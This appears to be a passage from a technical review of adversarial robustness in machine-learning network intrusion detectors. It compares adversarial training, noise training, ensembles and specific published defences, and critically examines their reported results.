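Fu and colleagues also state that benign behaviour has to dominate each group, because their method treats the largest cluster as normal. They add that an attacker who floods a rarely used service for long enough could make the attack traffic count as normal, and that comparing the service with similar ones helps only if those are still clean. Their threat model assumes that the attacker controls fewer than half of the devices.

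A new or rarely used service has too few flows to form a boundary, so its flows remain unclassified. Boundaries are also less stable for HTTP/2, a widely used web protocol, because it interleaves several exchanges in one connection, which can make two ordinary visits to the same site look quite different.

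## Training on clean, noisy and adversarial traffic together

IDSMorph adapts to a new network by relearning what is normal there. A more common approach is to train the detector on altered traffic before deployment. Researchers can add random noise to the flow records, simulate lost packets, or compute the changes an attacker would choose.

Papers use "hybrid" to describe training methods as well as the architectures covered earlier. Hybrid training mixes clean samples with perturbed, noisy or synthetic ones, or combines several training objectives. It is independent of architecture, since a plain multilayer perceptron can be trained this way and a model with convolutional, LSTM and transformer layers can be trained on clean traffic alone.

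### The mixed objective, one step at a time

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss on clean flows. Adversarial training adds the loss on perturbed copies of those flows. In a common form, training minimises the average of

(1 − α) · L(θ, x, y) + α · max L(θ, x + δ, y)

where the maximum covers every change δ that keeps each feature within ε of its original value. Here α is the weight on the perturbed copies, not the step size of PGD as in the earlier formula. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 trains on perturbed flows only.

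A training step starts with a small batch of flows. For each flow, PGD searches for the change within ε that raises the loss most, while the model's weights stay fixed.

The altered record should still describe possible traffic. Suppose PGD turns the first section's SSH flow into a record with 12.4 forward packets, 9.1 packets from the server and a duration of 2.6 seconds. An attacker can't send 0.4 of a packet and doesn't control the server's replies, so a projection restores the counts to 12 and 10. It keeps the longer duration, which the attacker can produce by waiting, and recalculates the packet rate as 22 / 2.6, or about 8.5 per second. Applying the projection only once, at the end, may undo much of the attack, so it works better after every PGD step.

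The training program then computes the loss on both copies, each labelled as an attack. In the earlier linear example, the clean flow scores 0.6 and the worst perturbed copy scores −0.24. With logistic loss, ln(1 + e^−score), the losses are 0.44 and 0.82, and α = 0.5 gives a combined loss of 0.63. The program adjusts the weights once to reduce this loss. It must compute new perturbations for the next batch because the model has changed.

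Adversarial training takes longer mostly because of the search for adversarial examples. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026) measured 1.2 minutes per pass through the training data for ordinary training and 2.8 minutes for adversarial training with ten PGD steps. Classifying a flow took 0.8 milliseconds either way.

### Why clean accuracy can fall

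Under worst-case changes, a feature is worth using only if it contributes more to an attack's score than the attacker can take away.

Suppose a feature is on average 0.15 higher in attack flows than in benign ones. It helps the detector identify attacks in clean traffic, so ordinary training gives it a positive weight. With ε = 0.2, however, an attacker can push the feature's average in attack flows below the benign average. Adversarial training then drives the weight towards zero, and the detector loses that evidence on clean traffic too.

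A larger α makes training discard more of this evidence to lower the worst-case loss. A larger ε covers bigger changes, but at some point the perturbed attack flows overlap with real benign flows, and no model can label both correctly. The choice of perturbation method determines how close training comes to finding the true maximum loss. A model trained against a weak method may resist only that method, so a later section covers perturbation methods left out of training.

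Adversarial training can also increase false alarms. In the earlier threshold example, an operator who lowered the threshold by 1, to catch attacks whose scores had been pushed down by that amount, would raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 9.2%. Adversarial training reshapes the whole boundary instead of moving one threshold, but it too can enlarge the region that the model labels as attack. Accuracy on a balanced test set can make the increase in false alarms look small.

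### Noise and worst-case changes

Noise training replaces the maximum in the objective with an average over random changes, usually drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two linear detectors illustrate the difference. One spreads its decision over 42 features with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and the other uses a single feature with a weight of 0.65.

| Change to the features | Shift in score, 42 small weights | Shift in score, one large weight |
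|---|---|---|
| Random noise, σ = 0.2 | typically 0.13 | typically 0.13 |
| Worst case, ε = 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| One used feature reads 1.0 too low | 0.10 | 0.65 |

Random noise disturbs both detectors equally, so training on it does not favour the one that resists an attacker. Worst-case training favours the detector with a single large weight, which is vulnerable to a sensor fault that corrupts the feature carrying that weight.

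Worst-case training at a small ε doesn't cover large random errors either. Random noise with σ = 0.2 moves about a third of the features by more than 0.2, which is outside the range used in training. Congestion can also move duration and rates well beyond that range.

### Smoothed labels, penalties and cleaned inputs

Some methods change the training objective without computing a worst-case perturbation. Label smoothing lowers the correct class's target below 100% and gives every other class a small, equal target. If s is the amount of smoothing and K is the number of classes, the correct class gets 1 − s + s/K and every other class gets s/K. With 15 classes and s = 0.1, the targets are about 0.907 and 0.007.

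Smoothing discourages extreme confidence, but it protects against attack only if it also moves the boundary between the classes. Halving every weight in the linear example lowers the attack flow's starting score from 0.6 to 0.3, but it also halves the attacker's change to the score, to 0.42, so the score still ends below zero.

Jacobian regularisation penalises the size of the gradient of the model's outputs with respect to its inputs, so small changes in the features affect the outputs less. The penalty applies only at the training flows, though, and a deep network's gradient may be much larger a short distance away.

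Denoising cleans the classifier's input without changing the classifier. An autoencoder learns from pairs of perturbed and clean records to turn a perturbed record into its clean version, and the classifier then receives the cleaned record. An attacker who knows about the autoencoder can treat it and the classifier as one network and compute a gradient through both.

Feature squeezing, a simpler kind of cleaning, rounds each feature to fewer possible values. *RobEns*, a 2024 study of traffic from internet-connected devices, found that it helped more against the query-based attacks ZOO and HopSkipJump than against transfer attacks. A likely reason is that query-based attacks compare the model's outputs for almost identical inputs, and rounding hides the small differences between those inputs.

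### Four defences against the same perturbed flows

Awad, Zakaria and Hassan (2025), in *An enhanced ensemble defense framework for boosting adversarial robustness of intrusion detection*, compared four of these methods on CIC-IDS2017. Their detector, a fully connected network, sorted flows into 15 classes with 98.11% accuracy on clean traffic. They computed perturbations against a smaller substitute network and used them to attack the detector.

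Two of their six attacks have not been described so far. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM in small steps, like PGD without a random starting point. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and moves the input the shortest distance across the resulting boundary. The table gives accuracy on the perturbed flows.

| Defence | DeepFool | BIM | JSMA | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
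|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 45% | 81% | 54% | 46% | 36% |
| Label smoothing | 81.7% | 82.8% | 81.3% | 83.7% | 82.9% | 80.4% |
| Adversarial training | 80.5% | 80.5% | 81.5% | 80.9% | 80.8% | 78.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 80.2% | 80.2% | 81.6% | 80.2% | 80.7% | 77.4% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 81.7% | 82.9% | 81.3% | 83.9% | 82.9% | 80.1% |

All four defences helped greatly against every attack except JSMA, which did little damage even without them. Label smoothing beat adversarial training on five of the six attacks, even though it needs no perturbed samples. Awad and colleagues also used smoothed labels when they trained on adversarial and noisy samples, so adding those samples seems to have slightly lowered accuracy.

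This ranking may not hold against an adaptive attacker. Awad and colleagues did not recompute the perturbations against the defended models, so they tested resistance only to perturbations designed for a substitute network. An attacker could train the substitute with smoothed labels too. Worst-case training should have the advantage when the attacker targets the defended model directly.

Label smoothing's overall accuracy on the perturbed flows is 85.9%, higher than its score against any single attack, so the overall figure cannot be an average of the six. Awad and colleagues write that their combined defence keeps high accuracy on clean traffic, but the main article gives a clean score only for the undefended network. A model that scores 80% under attack might be several points less accurate on clean traffic than the undefended network. A later section covers how they combine the four defences.

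Their perturbations were also very large. They scaled features to between 0 and 1 and set ε to 0.3 for PGD, which lets a flow's duration change by 30% of the full range in the data. To preserve the traffic's function, they removed about 20 features that a tree ensemble ranked as most important. But such a ranking measures how much a feature helps classification, not whether the attack needs that feature to work.

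### A penalty on each layer

Nasir and colleagues proposed LARAR, a method intended to find and protect the network layers that perturbations disturb most. They trained a network with two hidden layers on UNSW-NB15, weighting clean and perturbed flows equally (α = 0.5). They raised ε from near 0 to 0.3 over 20 passes through the data.

For each layer, they measured how much perturbing the input changed the outputs, relative to the size of the clean outputs. A score of 0.12 means the outputs changed by about 12%. They added these scores to the loss, each multiplied by a learned weight. They also attached a small classifier to each layer and penalized differences between the clean and perturbed copies.

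| Accuracy | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.2% | 12.5% | 8.9% | 15.3% |
| Adversarial training | 94.9% | 27.0% | 28.7% | 38.3% |
| LARAR | 95.0% | 31.5% | 33.2% | 42.5% |

LARAR was about four points more accurate than adversarial training under each attack, with no loss of clean accuracy. It still misclassified two-thirds of the flows perturbed by PGD, whereas random guessing on a two-class task would misclassify half. Accuracy can fall below 50% because PGD also pushes benign flows towards the attack label. The model with ordinary training had larger hidden layers, so its clean score is only an approximate baseline.

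The PGD attack was probably too weak. It took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1 from its starting point, while the budget was 0.3. On a linear detector, with the random start that Nasir and colleagues describe, it would move each feature an average of about 0.09 in the harmful direction, compared with 0.3 for FGSM. This would explain why both adversarially trained models did better under PGD than under FGSM, even though a well-configured PGD attack should do at least as much damage. The same settings would have weakened the training, because from the seventh pass on, the budget was larger than ten steps could cover.

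The layer weights did not work as intended either. They should be positive so that a large disturbance raises the loss, but training could always lower the loss by reducing them, and no constraint kept them from becoming negative. They ended at −19.29 and −19.12, so the term rewarded larger disturbances instead of penalising them.

The final values of the two weights mostly reflect the length of training. The optimiser moves a weight by about 0.001 per step when the gradient keeps the same sign, so the roughly 20,600 training steps were enough to take a weight from 1 to −19.6. This is a simpler explanation for the small gap between the weights than Nasir and colleagues' interpretation, which is that training found the more vulnerable layer.

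The disturbance scores fell during training, from 0.156 to 0.125 in the first layer and from 0.172 to 0.114 in the second. Other terms in the loss probably caused this, since one of them directly penalises changes in the last hidden layer. When Nasir and colleagues added only the layer weights to adversarial training, accuracy rose from 28.7% to 30.9%. They report no repeated runs, so a gain of this size could be due to chance.

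### Security curves

Ranking models at a single attack budget can be misleading. In elShehaby and Matrawy's depth study, the networks with one and four hidden layers were less than 5 points apart in recall at ε = 0.06 but 37 points apart at ε = 0.1. A security curve avoids this by plotting performance at every budget from zero upwards.

González-Ramos, Abril and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness evaluation of hybrid CNN-LSTM-transformer NIDS on evolving threats*, argue that such curves should be standard in testing intrusion detectors. Their model combines convolutional layers, a bidirectional LSTM and a transformer. They tested it on UNSW-NB15, CIC-IDS2017 and CICIoT2023, a newer dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices, and compared it with PGD-based adversarial training to measure how much the added robustness reduces accuracy.

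The evaluation used FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack at budgets up to ε = 0.05. AutoAttack runs several attacks in turn, including one that needs only to query the model, so a defence is less likely to look strong just because one attack was badly configured. The resulting curve is still an upper limit on the model's robustness, because a better attack could only lower it.

González-Ramos and colleagues also trained and tested the model on the official split of UNSW-NB15, which they describe as temporal. The model separated attacks from benign traffic with 94.20% accuracy and an F1 of 95.69%, which they take as evidence that it generalises under a shift in the data. The shift is mild, since both parts come from the same test network and traffic generator. Campos's random forest reached a balanced accuracy of 99.3% on this dataset even with campaigns held out, so a high score here is little evidence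 of performance on other networks.

### Training on simulated network faults

Researchers can prepare a detector for congestion by imitating what a congested network does to packets. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Rosetta* for traffic encrypted with TLS, the protocol that secures most websites. One of their tasks was to separate benign flows from malicious ones that used encrypted DNS requests.

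They replayed the same flows over seven networks and trained six neural networks on the packet-length sequences from the local network. The models included an LSTM, a transformer and several convolutional designs. The table gives the models' average F1 with and without Rosetta.

| Route and connection | Without Rosetta | With Rosetta |
|---|---|---|
| Within China, wired | 93.7% | 91.0% |
| South Korea to China, wired | 42.4% | 83.6% |
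| United States to China, wired | 37.9% | 82.5% |
| Within China, Wi-Fi | 87.3% | 87.1% |
| Within China, 4G | 76.5% | 83.3% |
| Within China, 3G | 40.0% | 79.1% |

The failures without Rosetta were almost total. On the route from the United States, the plain convolutional network reached 57.0% accuracy and an F1 of 36.3%. If that F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, a model that gave every flow the same label would get the same results.

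Xie and colleagues traced the failures to the way TCP handles loss and delay. Suppose a sender transmits packets of 517, 51, 163 and 380 bytes, and the second is lost before it reaches the sensor. The sensor may then record 517, 163, 380 and 51. If the packet is lost after passing the sensor, the sensor records the 51-byte packet twice. On slow connections, TCP may also merge small pieces of data into one packet, and a smaller maximum packet size causes large packets to be split.

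Rosetta imitates these effects with five algorithms: two that duplicate packets, two that delay them, and one that changes their sizes. Xie and colleagues applied random combinations of these algorithms to about 1.1 million flows from a separate dataset, producing about 120 variants of each flow. A neural network then learned, without labels, to give variants of the same flow similar embeddings. The classifiers trained on these embeddings instead of the raw packet lengths.

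In controlled tests of individual faults, 10% packet loss cut the accuracy of a convolutional network without Rosetta from over 99% to 78% and raised its false-positive rate from under 1% to 37%. A delay of 50 milliseconds cut its accuracy to about 55%, but with Rosetta it stayed above 86%. These tests stayed within the conditions Rosetta had simulated for training, which included packet losses of up to 10% and round-trip delays of up to 200 milliseconds. The results on real routes are stronger evidence because nobody chose those faults to match the simulation.

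Realistic faults seem to matter more than variety. When Xie and colleagues replaced their TCP-based algorithms with random masking or swapping of packets, the same convolutional network's average accuracy across the seven networks fell from 87.7% to about 70%. That is lower than the 75% average of its published scores without any augmentation. The average F1 scores are about 47% for the random methods and 87.5% for the TCP-based version, but the comparison probably mixes two versions of F1, because some of the scores for the random methods are lower than a two-class average could be at the same accuracy.

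*Data Augmentation for Traffic Classification* (2024) found that masking and changing packet order suit traffic classifiers better than changing the size of the values. This is consistent with Xie and colleagues, because even the best random changes may imitate TCP poorly.

Fu and colleagues trained IDSMorph with random changes much like those that failed in the Rosetta comparison, yet it performed well under transmission faults. Its moving boundaries are a likely reason, since in the ablation tests they mattered far more than this training did.

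Rosetta also trades some accuracy for robustness. With Rosetta, the convolutional network's accuracy on traffic from the local network where it was trained fell from 99.9% to 95.2%. If the error rate were the same for both classes, the example network in the first section would produce nearly 50,000 false alerts a day. In a separate task, identifying which application produced a flow, a transformer trained elsewhere had an F1 of 96.5% in South Korea without Rosetta and 83.8% with it. Xie and colleagues attribute such losses to Rosetta discarding features that are generally unstable but useful when the new network resembles the old one.

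More recently, in *A multimodal and perturbation-aware learning approach for robust traffic classification*, Guarino, Bovenzi and colleagues train classifiers to handle other faults: out-of-order packets, flows the sensor only partly captures, and replies that take a different route from the requests.

### One model under both kinds of change

A few studies test the same system against both evasion attacks and a changed environment. Hakim and colleagues tested undefended models this way, and the two models that did best on a new network lost the most accuracy under the HopSkipJump attack.

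Fu and colleagues tested IDSMorph against three kinds of evasion as well as transmission faults. Attackers tunnelled traffic through layers of encrypted proxies, sent it slowly with random packet sizes and timing, or matched the packet lengths of normal traffic. IDSMorph's F1 fell by less than 2 points, while the other detectors lost more than 66. These strategies are realistic, but Fu and colleagues designed them by hand instead of optimising them against the model, so the result does not show how well IDSMorph would detect optimised attacks.

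*Evaluation to Integration* (2026) examines an ensemble of conventional machine-learning models under FGSM and when moved between datasets. Olukola and Rahimi (2026) also address gradient-based attacks and distribution shift together, using a defence based on disagreement between models, uncertainty and how unusual a flow looks. However, they treat both as attacks, which is a different problem from unintended congestion.

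These studies do not show how adversarial training affects a detector's performance on another network. It could help, because it discourages reliance on small differences between the classes, many of which may be accidents of one dataset. It could also do harm, because it favours features that separate the classes by more than the attacker can change, and such a feature may be a shortcut. For example, if the time-to-live gap between the classes in UNSW-NB15 exceeds the attack budget, adversarial training would make the detector rely more on that shortcut.

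## Combining several models in an ensemble

Adversarial training strengthens a single model, but an attacker may still find a weakness in it. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, so an altered attack usually has to get past most of them. The models can be of different kinds, such as a neural network and a random forest, or all of the same kind.

### Ways to combine models

In hard voting, each model labels the flow and the majority label wins. In soft voting, the ensemble averages the models' probabilities. Suppose five detectors put the probability of an attack at 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. Hard voting labels the flow benign by three to two, while soft voting raises an alert because the average is 0.6.

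Soft voting also lets a few confident models outweigh the others. If an attacker pushes two of the five scores down to 0.05 while the other three stay at 0.6, the average is 0.38 and the flow passes, although three models still classify it as an attack.

Stacking, which some papers call meta-learning, trains a further model on the outputs of the others. This final model might learn to give more weight to the random forest for floods and to the neural network for password guessing. But if it is trained only on clean traffic, the models it learns to favor may not be the most reliable on perturbed traffic.

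Bagging and boosting each build an ensemble from models of the same kind. Bagging trains the models on different random samples, as in a random forest, and boosting trains them in sequence to correct earlier errors, as in XGBoost. Random forests and XGBoost are therefore already ensembles of trees, even when a study counts each as one model.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose an altered attack gets past each of five models with probability p, and the models fail independently of one another. The attack evades a hard vote if at least three models miss it, which happens with probability

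10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

| Evasion rate for each model | Evasion rate for the majority |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8% |
| 40% | 31.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 68.3% |
| 80% | 94.2% |

Voting therefore helps when each model catches most of the altered attacks, and makes things worse when each model misses most of them.

The figures in the table hold only if the models make their errors independently. If all five models fail on the same 20% of flows, the majority also misses 20%. Real ensembles fall in between. Suppose 15% of the altered flows fool all five models, and each model also misses about 6% of the rest independently. Each model still misses 20% overall, but the majority misses 15.2%, because voting corrects nearly all of the errors that the models don't share.

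Detectors are likely to make the same mistakes, since they usually train on the same flows and use the same features. Transfer attacks, such as those between the TIKI-TAKA detectors, depend on this overlap. A shortcut in the dataset causes the same problem when the detectors run on another network. If every member of the ensemble relies on the time-to-live, for example, all of them will probably fail there.

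The voting rule also affects false alarms. If five models each flag 1% of benign flows independently, a majority vote flags about 0.001%. An ensemble that raises an alert whenever any member does would miss 0.03% of the altered attacks in the 20% case, but it would flag 4.9% of benign flows, or about 49,000 false alerts a day on the first section's example network.

Researchers have tried to make ensemble members fail on different inputs. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) describes Adaptive Diversity Promoting, which trains the members to differ in the probabilities they assign to every class except the most likely one. The method needs a detector that distinguishes several types of attack, because with only two classes, benign and attack, the probability of the most likely class determines the other.

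Diversity also protects less against an attacker who knows every model in the ensemble and can compute a gradient through a soft vote among neural networks.

### Fifteen models under the same eight attacks

Alatawi compared single models, ensembles and adversarial training on 6.3 million flows from NF-UQ-NIDS, of which 82% were benign. Alatawi merged the twenty attack types into one class and randomly assigned 80% of the flows to the training set.

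Alatawi generated the perturbations by applying eight methods to one substitute model, a feed-forward neural network with two hidden layers. The methods were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, JSMA, ZOO, HopSkipJump and two versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack: CW2, which keeps the overall change small, and CW∞, which keeps the largest change to any one feature small. Each method altered 25,653 test flows. Alatawi then tested the substitute and 14 other models on these flows, which was a transfer attack for the other 14.

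On average, 56% of the altered flows passed as normal. PGD, FGSM and DeepFool transferred best, with median success rates between 82% and 88% across the models. HopSkipJump averaged 53% and CW2 47%, while JSMA and CW∞ had the lowest medians.

The next table covers five of the fifteen models, including LightGBM, a gradient-boosting library similar to XGBoost. The last two columns are estimates based on the published scores and sample counts.

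| Undefended model | Recall on clean attacks | FPR | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network (the substitute) | 92% | about 2% | about 82% |
| Random forest | 97% | under 1% | about 71% |
| XGBoost | 97% | about 1% | about 52% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 91% | about 1% | about 32% |
| LightGBM | 98% | about 6% | about 25% |

Clean scores predicted robustness poorly. The random forest had one of the best clean scores but was among the easiest models to evade. LightGBM was the hardest to evade, but it flagged several times as many benign flows as the other models, which may explain part of its advantage.

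Like the substitute, the multilayer perceptron is a feed-forward network, but with one hidden layer instead of two. The altered flows fooled it far less often than they fooled the substitute, so perturbations computed on one neural network can largely fail on a similar one.

### What voting and adversarial training added

Alatawi built three ensembles from the nine models that performed best on clean data. The attack success rate was 60% with hard voting, 55% with soft voting and 52% with stacking. The nine members' estimated rates average about 55%, so combining them gained almost nothing, and LightGBM alone did better than any ensemble. Seven of the nine members were built from decision trees, so they probably share weaknesses.

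The average conceals large differences between perturbation methods, as the table shows.

| Defence | Average attack success | PGD | FGSM | CW∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensembles | 52–60% | 98% | 95% | 9% |
| Adversarially trained single models | 25% | 5% | 3% | 39% |
| Adversarially trained ensemble | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Majority voting accounts for the plain ensembles' results. PGD fooled most of the models, so the majority was usually wrong, and PGD's success rate rose to 98%. If nine independent models each missed 85% of the altered attacks, a majority vote would miss 99%. CW∞ fooled few of the models, and the vote corrected most of their errors.

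Alatawi applied adversarial training to the single models, retraining them on clean and perturbed flows. The attacks' average success rate fell from 56% to 25%, but ZOO still succeeded 44% of the time, and CW∞ succeeded far more often than it had against the plain ensembles. Neither adversarial training nor the ensembles worked better against every attack.

The adversarially trained ensemble combined copies of LightGBM through bagging and boosting. It caught every altered flow from seven of the attack methods but missed 27% of those from ZOO, which accounts for the 3% average miss rate.

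Combining models probably accounts for only a small part of this improvement. Alatawi ranks the defences with a Robustness Index, which adds balanced accuracy and macro-F1, subtracts the attack success rate, and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. The adversarially trained single models averaged 0.80 and the ensemble scored 0.98, but an adversarially trained LightGBM alone scored 0.95, only 0.03 below the ensemble.

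The abstract describes the improvement as a fall from 41% to 3%, but the results section gives the undefended average as 56%, which fits the published recall figures.

### A label for altered flows

The 3% also depends on how Alatawi trained the defended models, which classified each flow as normal, attack or adversarial. Every perturbed flow in the training data was labelled adversarial, and the same eight methods produced the perturbed flows for training and testing. The random split may have inflated the result further by putting near-copies of the test flows in the training data.

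A model trained like this can succeed by detecting signs that a record was edited, without recognising the underlying attack. Such signs exist, since a second classifier in the same study was 97% accurate at identifying the method used to alter a flow, and almost perfect on FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and ZOO. Alatawi notes that this classifier can only choose among the methods in its training data.

Some of the traces probably come from editing feature values directly. For example, FGSM can produce a fractional packet count. An attacker who delays or pads real packets would leave no such trace, because the exporter would still count whole packets.

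All the perturbed flows were malicious, so the models had no examples of benign flows with unusual values. Congestion produces such flows, so a detector that treats any sign of alteration as malicious could raise many false alarms during an outage. The results don't measure this risk, because the test set contained no altered benign traffic either. They also don't show how the ensemble would handle a ninth perturbation method, which a later section discusses along with other defences.

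### A second check on benign verdicts

*Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues, 2026) combines stacking with an autoencoder. Seven classifiers, including a random forest, a multilayer perceptron and k-nearest neighbours, pass their predictions to a logistic regression. If the regression labels a flow as an attack, the system raises an alert. Otherwise, an autoencoder trained on benign traffic checks the flow again, and the system raises an alert if the reconstruction error is too high.

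Soltani and colleagues attacked the system with FGSM and with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to alter attack records so that a second network classifies them as benign. They limited both methods to features they thought an attacker could change. They also added records altered in these ways to the training data.

K-nearest neighbours, which labels a flow from the most similar training flows, is a useful comparison because it is part of the stack and can also detect intrusions on its own. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

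| Test traffic | NSL-KDD, full system | NSL-KDD, k-nearest neighbours | UNSW-NB15, full system | UNSW-NB15, k-nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 84.2 | 77.1 | 73.6 | 81.5 |
| With GAN perturbations | 77.2 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 82.0 |
| With FGSM perturbations | 89.2 | 83.6 | 78.1 | 83.0 |
| With both | 84.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 82.9 |

The full system performed best on NSL-KDD. On UNSW-NB15, k-nearest neighbours had the best F1 in every condition, even though it was trained only on clean data. The stack included this model and could have matched its F1 by using its predictions alone, but scored lower.

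On unmodified UNSW-NB15 traffic, Soltani and colleagues report a detection rate of 99.97% but an accuracy of only 77.7%, likely because of false alarms. Attacks make up about 55% of the official test set, so these figures imply that the system flagged about half of the benign flows.

The autoencoder adds some false alarms because its threshold is the 95th percentile of reconstruction errors on validation data. If those data are benign, the autoencoder flags about 5% of the benign flows that reach it.

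Adversarial training had a much larger effect than the autoencoder. On UNSW-NB15, it raised the stack's detection rate from 86.1% to 99.8%, whereas adding the autoencoder without adversarial training raised it only to 86.2%. On NSL-KDD, adversarial training raised the rate from 72.4% to 90.3%, and adding the autoencoder then brought it to 93.0%. Soltani and colleagues do not give false-positive rates for these steps, so it is unclear how much of each gain came from raising more alerts.

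### SHIELD-IDS and a misleading gain

*SHIELD-IDS* (Zaman and Shahzad, 2026) applies two filters before a hard vote. The first is an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats records that become separated after few splits as anomalies. The system immediately labels these as malicious. The second filter replaces each value with the median of itself and its two neighbours to remove isolated spikes. Six classifiers then vote: a random forest, a support vector machine, logistic regression, a neural network, XGBoost and LightGBM.

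Zaman and Shahzad apply the median filter to flow features. The filter suits images because neighbouring pixels are usually similar, but neighbouring columns in a flow record may be unrelated, so the filter can erase useful values along with the perturbation.

They tested the system on CIC-IDS2017 with FGSM perturbations computed against the neural network and ZOO perturbations computed against the random forest.

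| Model | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Neural network, undefended | 72.0% |
| Random forest, undefended | 79.5% |
| Voting alone | 83.0% |
| SHIELD-IDS | 84.5% |
| Logistic regression, undefended | 86.0% |
| Support vector machine, undefended | 86.5% |

Zaman and Shahzad report a gain of 17.4 percentage points over the undefended neural network, but the increase from 72.0% to 84.5% is 12.5 points, or 17.4% in relative terms. Two of the ensemble's undefended members scored higher than the complete system.

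Even those two scores show no ability to detect attacks. If 86.5% of the test flows belonged to one class, a model that gave every flow that label would get exactly the support vector machine's accuracy, precision and F1. With the same class sizes, the published scores for SHIELD-IDS imply that it labelled none of the smaller class correctly, so it either missed every attack or flagged every benign flow, depending on which class was smaller. The rise from 72.0% to 84.5% is therefore no evidence of robustness.

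On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, SHIELD-IDS reached 89.5% accuracy, while several undefended classifiers reached 94.0%. Zaman and Shahzad attribute the lower accuracy mainly to the isolation forest flagging legitimate traffic. They leave attacks designed against the full system to future work.

### Disagreement as a warning

A vote discards the information that the members disagreed. If a perturbation fools only some members, their disagreement is a sign that something is wrong. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* describes one defence that labels an input "uncertain" when the base classifiers agree too little.

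*AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) computes a suspicion score for each flow as a weighted sum of the disagreement among ensemble members, the uncertainty of their averaged prediction and the flow's distance from benign traffic. It also uses this distance to guess which of two categories a perturbation belongs to, then gives more weight to the members that did best on that category in training.

They tested six models on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 under seven perturbations. Five were optimised attacks, including FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner. The other two, which they call distribution-shift attacks, need no knowledge of the model. One adds random noise to every feature, and the other shifts every feature by a constant. The table gives accuracy in classifying traffic by type.

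| Test traffic | Plain voting | Adversarially trained ensemble | AMDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five optimised attacks, average | 92.5% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Random noise | 54.5% | 53.4% | 83.8% |
| Constant shift | 49.1% | 48.9% | 55.2% |
| All seven, average | 80.9% | 80.3% | 84.8% |
| Clean | 98.3% | 99.3% | 96.3% |

AMDS's whole gain over plain voting came from noise and shifts, mostly noise. It did slightly worse than plain voting on the optimised attacks and on clean traffic. The two categories of perturbation also differed in size. The noise added to each feature had a standard deviation of 5% of that feature's own standard deviation, while FGSM could move a feature by at most 2%. The larger changes may explain both the greater damage and why AMDS could tell the categories apart without error.

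The noise result is still relevant to environmental change, because the noise resembles measurement error more than evasion. PGD-based adversarial training did not help against it, as expected from training at a smaller ε.

The suspicion score looks much less useful at a fixed threshold. Olukola and Rahimi report an AUROC of 0.943 for detecting FGSM perturbations, but in a separate test the score flagged only 2.4% of FGSM flows at a threshold they had tuned to flag 10% of clean flows. A score with that AUROC would have to flag more FGSM flows at that threshold, so the two figures must come from different conditions. One possible cause is that the system accepts a prediction without further checks when the ensemble members are confident and agree.

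They also tried two attacks built with knowledge of AMDS's design, and the stronger one succeeded 4.2% of the time. However, both failed to lower the suspicion score, and a plain vote kept 95.8% accuracy against the stronger attack, slightly more than AMDS did. The attacks were too weak to show much about either defence.

On UNSW-NB15, AMDS was no more accurate than plain voting (52.7% against 52.9%). Olukola and Rahimi suggest that the same ε does more damage on this dataset because it has 190 features instead of 77, which agrees with the earlier linear example.

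### Choosing one defence for each flow

In *SAGE*, Chen, Gungor and colleagues (2025) selected one model to label each traffic flow instead of having several models vote. They trained ten defended versions of a detector, using methods such as adversarial training, added noise and feature squeezing. They recorded which version handled each perturbed training flow best, then trained another classifier to predict the best version for a new flow.

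The selector was trained on nine attack methods at ε = 0.1 and tested on the same methods at 0.01, 0.2 and 0.3. The table gives macro-F1 averaged over the nine methods. The last column shows the score a perfect selector would achieve.

| Dataset | Best single defence | SAGE | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 76.2 | 85.0 | 93.4 |
| WUSTL-IIoT-2021 | 59.5 | 61.4 | 83.3 |
| X-IIoTID | 80.3 | 84.9 | 95.9 |
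| Edge-IIoTset | 79.7 | 82.6 | 86.5 |

Gains of two to nine points are worthwhile, but the abstract reports an average improvement of 201%. That figure is the mean of the relative gains for each attack on WUSTL-IIoT-2021 alone. The DeepFool result dominates this average because macro-F1 rose from 2.1 to 40.5, a relative gain of 1,800%. SAGE did worse than the best single defence on five of the nine attacks in that dataset.

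Chen and colleagues also left some attack methods out of the selector's training. Withholding DeepFool lowered macro-F1 under that attack on WUSTL-IIoT-2021 from 36.2 to 1.0. Withholding CaFA, an attack that respects constraints between features, lowered macro-F1 under CaFA on Edge-IIoTset from 70.5 to 31.1. The averages over all nine attacks barely changed, because the other methods were still in the training data. The selector seems to have learned which defence suits each known method, which helped little against a new one.

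### Mateen and changing benign traffic

An ensemble can also include models suited to different periods. *Mateen* (Alotaibi and Maffeis, 2024) does this with autoencoders trained only on benign traffic. When benign traffic changes, an autoencoder that is not updated reconstructs it poorly and raises false alarms.

Mateen collects incoming flows in batches of 50,000. A statistical test compares their reconstruction errors with those of recent benign flows. If the distributions differ, Mateen picks a small, varied sample, usually 500 flows, for an analyst to label. If the current model's F1 on the sample is below 99%, Mateen updates the ensemble. It retrains a long-lived autoencoder on all the benign flows gathered so far and tunes a copy of it on only the new benign flows.

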